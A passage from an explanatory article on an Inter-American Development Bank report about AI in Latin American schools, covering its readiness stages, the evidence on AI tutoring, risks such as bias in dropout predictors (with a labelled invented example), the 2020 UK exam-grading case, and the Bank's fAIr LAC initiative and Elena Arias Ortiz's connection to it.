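| Connectivity | Few schools online, often with poor service | All schools in covered areas online, and some remote ones | All or most schools online, some with meaningful connectivity |
| Digital resources | Basic tools | Simple platforms in wide use | Checked materials within a shared learning system |
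| Teachers' skills | Below the minimum, with no standards | Most teachers trained in at least one area | Many teachers able to adapt technology to their lessons |
| Governance | No plan, weak data systems | Separate data systems, no official roadmap | Efficient systems, main processes digital |

A ministry can use the table to find its weakest area and decide what to fix next. The report recommends advancing all five conditions at roughly the same pace, since good laptops are of little use to teachers who can't work with them. This is hard to reconcile with its other advice, which is to fit the investment to the program. Showing a video to a class takes one device, and an early-warning system needs central pupil records but no pupil laptops. For a ministry with little money, starting from one program and supplying what it requires seems better.

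### Reception and later evidence

The Bank's post on *AI and Education* of 21 May 2025 summarized the report for a wider public as three goals, five conditions and three stages, and warned that AI is "not a silver bullet". In *Artificial Intelligence and Education in Latin America*, the education foundation ProFuturo read the report as a "veiled warning" that the region must learn from its mistakes or see more broken promises. ProFuturo is sympathetic to the report, having worked with the Bank on the teachers' questionnaire that the report recommends.

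Arias Ortiz also took part in the IDB's 2025 event on AI and education in Washington. The agenda from The Biz Nation, an education company whose founders opened the event, lists "Elena Arias" among the panel speakers. The IDB reports that the speakers collectively concluded that basic infrastructure and equity come first and that AI should complement teachers. These conclusions are close to the report's positions, but there is no known record of what she said.

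In October 2025 the Bank and Universidad Austral held a meeting in Buenos Aires to discuss the report's findings. IDB's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), a post of 29 April that Arias Ortiz is not known to have written, describes two Argentine provinces that use AI to identify pupils at risk. Mendoza built its predictions into the platform that runs its schools and trained teachers to act on them. Santa Fe used fifteen years of individual records. Both cases fit the report's argument that data and staff must come before AI, but the Bank gives no figures for dropout or learning in either province. Participants at the Buenos Aires meeting concluded that governments should gather local evidence before expanding such programs.

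Research elsewhere has grown quickly from a small base. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 studies of AI in schools for Stanford University and found only 20 that could credibly show cause and effect. Later that year, Walker, Fesler and colleagues increased the count to 52. Research on tools that students use themselves grew fastest. AI appeared more likely to support learning when students used it to understand new material, though Walker and colleagues warn against generalising the findings to all American schools.

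The finding about new material supports the authors' insistence on deciding what a tool is for before buying it. Rori is at least built to teach new material, since each of its lessons includes an explanation. But the authors seem to worry too little about pupils' ordinary use of chatbots. They treat it mainly as a problem of plagiarism, though pupils who are honest about using a chatbot can still learn less. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that the OECD found in 2026 that students often produce better work with AI, but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it.

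The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, went further in January 2026 and judged that generative AI's potential harms to young people's learning and development currently outweigh its benefits. Penuel (2026) objected in *NEPC Review* that Brookings had not weighed the evidence systematically. An overall verdict for or against AI seems premature, because there are so few causal studies and the results depend on how pupils use the tools.

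Newer trials also make comparisons that the Ghanaian one could not. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers gave British pupils on the mathematics platform Eedi either written hints or a one-to-one tutoring chat. Pupils in the chats were randomly assigned a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. This let the trial compare AI with a person and with a cheaper form of help, rather than with no help. But human tutors supervised LearnLM, whereas Arias Ortiz and colleagues recommend AI tutors especially for schools that have no tutors to spare.

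## AI risks in schools and the fAIr LAC initiative

Schools that lack tutors may also lack staff to notice when an AI tutor teaches badly. Arias Ortiz and her colleagues briefly discuss this kind of risk in the 2025 report. They note that the risks are not unique to AI, but they want ministries to consider them before bringing AI into schools.

### What could go wrong

Their first worry is that pupils with a device and a good connection at home can use AI far more than pupils without them, so the technology may widen the gaps it was supposed to narrow. Putting an AI tutor in every poor school would not solve the problem either. In fAIr LAC's 2020 founding paper, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, Cabrol, González and colleagues warned against a future in which the poor get mass technology and only the rich get personal attention.

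On plagiarism, Arias Ortiz and colleagues cite an American analysis that detected AI in about 10 per cent of assignments and found 3 per cent to be almost entirely AI-written. Those figures date from early 2024 and depend on detection software, which the researchers expect to become less reliable as AI models improve. They suggest that teachers decide in advance how to handle cheating and set some work that uses AI openly.

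A model trained on material that reflects outdated teaching methods may also repeat those methods in the lessons it produces. The paper recommends that ministries adapt such tools to the national curriculum and to materials that follow good practice.

Privacy is probably the hardest of these problems for the region. Software that listens to lessons and coaches the teacher needs recordings of children, which few existing programs require. Italian authorities briefly restricted ChatGPT over age checks and its use of personal data. Many Latin American and Caribbean governments would find it difficult to do the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group*, Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues (2025) counted nine borrowing countries with no law on personal data. Another 17 had one, but many lacked a working authority to enforce it.

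According to a summary table in the report, the software may stigmatise weaker pupils if classmates can see who gets the easy exercises. A head who relies on automatic reports may also lose touch with what is happening in the school.

### How a dropout predictor becomes biased

Arias Ortiz and colleagues compare early-warning systems for dropout with software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Both find patterns in old records and apply them to new people. The court software wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants.

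Bias can enter a model through the records it learns from. In 2015 Amazon experimented with a hiring model trained on ten years of the company's recruitment decisions. Cabrol and colleagues explain that the model came to favour men because most of the industry's workers were men. Similarly, if teachers have tended to hold back children from one group who were doing no worse than others, "repeated a year" means something different for that group, but a model would treat it the same way for every child.

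AI systems can also work poorly for groups that are underrepresented in their data. Cabrol and colleagues cite a study of commercial face-recognition services in which the error rate was 0.8 per cent for white men and 34.7 per cent for women with dark skin, because the training pictures mostly showed lighter-skinned people. They also say that poor rural areas in Latin America and the Caribbean often have little or no data. A model that predicts school dropout may therefore have the least data on the children who most need help.

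Developers can also overestimate a model's accuracy if they test it on the same pupils whose data they used to train it, because the training data already included those pupils' outcomes. An accurate model can also become less accurate as conditions change. For example, a model trained on attendance before the pandemic might give wrong predictions when applied to attendance afterwards.

A ministry has to check a model's errors separately for each group of students. Suppose a model scores 1,000 sixth-graders, 800 in towns and 200 in the countryside, where schools still keep attendance on paper.

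| Invented figures | Towns | Countryside | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who will drop out | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 136 (85%) | 40 (50%) | 176 (73%) |
| Pupils who will stay | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 64 (10%) | 12 (10%) | 76 (10%) |

The model is right about 860 of the 1,000 pupils, but it misses half of the rural children who will drop out, compared with 15 per cent of those in towns. If only flagged pupils get help, the 40 rural children it misses will get none. An official who sees only the overall accuracy of 86 per cent may well be satisfied with the model.

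The ministry could lower the cut-off for rural pupils. Suppose the model then identifies 68 of the 80 future dropouts, the same 85 per cent as in towns, but also flags 36 of the 120 pupils who would have stayed. The rural false-alarm rate has then risen from 10 to 30 per cent, so the two groups have equal detection rates but different false-alarm rates.

González, Ortiz and Sánchez (2020), in *Uso responsável da IA para as políticas públicas*, a technical manual from fAIr LAC and the OECD, warn that satisfying one mathematical definition of fairness can mean violating another. (This is Teresa Ortiz, not Elena Arias Ortiz.) They argue that the acceptable error rate depends on what the system is for. A fairly inaccurate model can be useful if its users know its limits, and an accurate one can still do harm if they don't.

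The comparison with the courts is weaker when it comes to false alarms. In court, a false alarm can deprive a defendant of freedom. In a school, it may lead to an unnecessary visit to the family, while a missed case means a child drops out without anyone trying to help. A ministry should therefore usually accept more false alarms to miss fewer children, as long as flagged children get help and teachers don't treat the flag as a verdict on the child.

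### The British exam grades of 2020

Arias Ortiz and colleagues cite a real failure in education, the UK government's use of an algorithm to set final school grades in 2020. They write that the algorithm clearly favoured pupils at elite schools and disproportionately lowered the marks of disadvantaged pupils. In their view, officials trusted the results without fully understanding the biases.

That account is broadly right. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and a statistical model adjusted the grades that teachers proposed. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Will grading problems cause an algorithm backlash?* (2020), 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had expected. Students protested in the streets. Within days the government went back to grades based on teachers' assessments, and the prime minister later blamed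 a "mutant algorithm", according to Data Smart Schools' *Algorithmically down-grading education* (2020).

In England, teachers ranked their pupils in every subject, and the model gave them roughly the same spread of grades that earlier pupils at the school had earned. An outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore be marked down. Where only a handful of pupils took a subject, the school had too few past results to use, so the teachers' own grades, which were generally more generous, counted instead. Private schools have more of these small classes, so their pupils benefited.

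Arias Ortiz and colleagues attribute the case to a lack of institutional capacity and AI literacy, which seems only partly right. The officials wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades across schools steady, and a model based on past results does that. Better training might have helped them foresee what would happen to individual pupils, but ministers and regulators had put stable national results first. The model also used fairly simple statistics, with no machine learning. Cabrol and colleagues describe the underlying danger better when they warn that a working AI system can still do harm if the policy behind it is wrong.

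### Audits, appeals and children's data

Of their proposed remedies, Arias Ortiz and colleagues most fully develop regular audits, which check automated systems for errors such as benefits that go to the wrong people. They would like outsiders to be able to take part, and they expect audits to make ministries better at judging the systems they build or buy. They also want the public to have a clear way to contest a system, and companies and agencies to be accountable for what they develop.

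Appeals and audits catch different mistakes. A British student who received a low grade knew at once and could complain, although the 2020 appeals process was poor. A rural child whom a dropout model misses will never learn that the model exists. In the invented example, appeals would not reveal the 40 missed children, but an audit would if it followed up every pupil a year later and counted the errors by group.

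The authors would require strong rules on children's data for any program that uses personal records or classroom recordings. They recommend that officials have enough AI literacy to understand how an algorithm combines data and why a confident answer may be false, with support and monitoring from the planning stage onwards. Alex Bowers of Columbia University makes similar recommendations for early-warning systems in ITU News' *AI and big data deployed to prevent school dropout*. He says they should be accurate, open to scrutiny, useful for action and accountable, and that local communities should help design them.

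All this is sensible but general. The report's discussion of audits does not specify a schedule or an acceptable gap between groups. A ministry that wants a procedure has to consult more technical guidance, and the Bank has published a good deal of it through fAIr LAC.

### fAIr LAC and its tools

The Bank approved the first fAIr LAC project on 24 April 2019, with a budget of US$0.53 million, according to the *Fair LAC* entry in Early Warning System, a database of development-bank projects. The initiative launched publicly late that year. Marcelo Cabrol, Natalia González, Cristina Pombo and Roberto Sánchez wrote the founding paper, and Pombo coordinated the initiative.

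They wanted governments to use AI responsibly to improve social services, including education, health and social protection, and so reduce inequality. They used the OECD's principles from May 2019, which cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. Six countries in the region had already adopted these principles, but few had worked out what they required of a ministry in practice. Choosing to concentrate on that problem, they planned to build a network of experts, train people and develop ways of checking AI systems for risk.

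They also told governments to start from a social problem and ask whether AI was necessary and proportionate. The 2025 report gives schools similar advice about technology in general, but the idea is common and may not have come from fAIr LAC.

The results include an online course and a set of manuals. fAIr LAC lists a guide to algorithmic audits, an ethical self-assessment for start-ups and a data protection guide for schools that teach online. The manual by González and colleagues, which is for technical teams, has checklists, a standard form for describing a model and its limits, worked code examples, and a section on models that perform worse for some groups than for others, the problem in the invented example.

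*Responsible use of AI for public policy*, a separate fAIr LAC manual, explains how to plan AI projects to officials without a technical background. Arias Ortiz and colleagues cite it under the names of Sánchez Ávalos, Pombo and others when they tell governments that tools for responsible AI already exist. The Bank's catalogue lists the same six people in a different order, as Hermosilla, González Alarcón and colleagues (2021). Three of the six had also written the founding paper.

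The manual's worksheet, fAIr LAC's *Project Design and Feasibility Sheet* (2022), first requires officials to state the problem, whom it affects and how many people that is (for example, the number of students who drop out). They must also say why the problem is a priority and whether anyone has already tried using AI to address it.

### A school pilot in Uruguay

fAIr LAC also runs pilots through local hubs, partly to learn from them and partly so that other countries can copy them. Its education pilot is in Montevideo. fAIr LAC's *School dropout* describes a model that predicts which secondary students are likely to disengage, so that schools, officials and families can act. The executing body is AGESIC, Uruguay's digital-government agency, and the country's data-protection law applies.

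Uruguay's previous system raised an alarm only after a pupil had repeatedly missed class, while the new one was meant to predict absences. ITU News reported that the developers would first test it in a few schools and adjust it to remove biases that could disadvantage students. Testing it before wider use is right, but no results are known, so it is not yet clear whether fAIr LAC's methods produce a fairer predictor.

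The Bank's spokesman on the project was Marcelo Pérez, almost certainly the Marcelo Pérez-Alfaro who co-wrote the 2025 report. Arias Ortiz has no known role in the project.

### Expansion and the Bank's AI framework

The Bank set aside another US$150,000 for pilots in April 2023, according to the IDB's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative*. This brought the total, including the original project, to US$680,000, about what the Bank had budgeted for its education-statistics project ten years earlier. There may have been other funds, but fAIr LAC seems to have begun as a small operation that mostly produced guidance.

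In November 2023 the Bank and its innovation laboratory, IDB Lab, relaunched fAIr LAC as fAIr LAC+. The IDB (2023) promised governments a single place to get advice, training and tools. The new version would help them write regulations, adopt AI and build skills. It would also set up a regional network of AI research centres and support "sandboxes", controlled settings where governments can test a technology or rule before applying it widely.

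In the January 2025 framework, Vargas and colleagues set out how the whole IDB Group should approach AI, through institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people. They planned for fAIr LAC+ to coordinate AI work across the Group, so that specialists in schools, health or transport wouldn't each have to solve the same problems alone. They also separate the risks of a single system, such as bias or opacity, from those that grow as the technology spreads, such as manipulation, market concentration and inequality. In schools, a biased model for predicting dropout is an example of the first kind, and unequal access to AI tutors is an example of the second.

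### Arias Ortiz's connection with fAIr LAC

Arias Ortiz has no known post in fAIr LAC. Her closest documented tie is the paper on the uses and effects of AI in education that she helped coordinate for the initiative. She also commented on two early fAIr LAC publications. Cabrol and colleagues thank "Elena Arias" and 15 other people for support and comments on the founding paper, and González and colleagues thank her by her full name for the same help with the data manual.

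Arias Ortiz was a sensible choice to read the draft, because the Bank's Social Sector, which includes the Education Division, published fAIr LAC's manuals, and education was one of the services the initiative aimed to improve. But reading a colleague's draft is ordinary work at a research institution and doesn't make her a founder of the initiative.

Vargas and Muente Kunigami led the work on the framework. They name Arias Ortiz as one of 25 people from the team that prepared it, but nothing indicates which passages she worked on. She led the 2024 project on digital transformation, but that project belonged to the Education Division and has no known link to fAIr LAC.

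She also spoke at the Bank's first Regional Dialogue on AI Policies, a two-day meeting with Costa Rica's government. It very likely took place in 2025, since the Bank announced the second for 2026. The other panellists were Miguel Porrúa, Arturo Muente and Pau Puig, also from the Bank, and all four had worked on the framework. Their fields are government, connectivity and education, so the panel was probably about the Bank's AI work in different sectors, with Arias Ortiz covering schools. The moderator was Daniel Méndez, the presidential secretary for innovation in El Salvador, one of the two pilot countries in her 2024 project. The Bank offers recordings of the panels, but there is no known transcript of her remarks.
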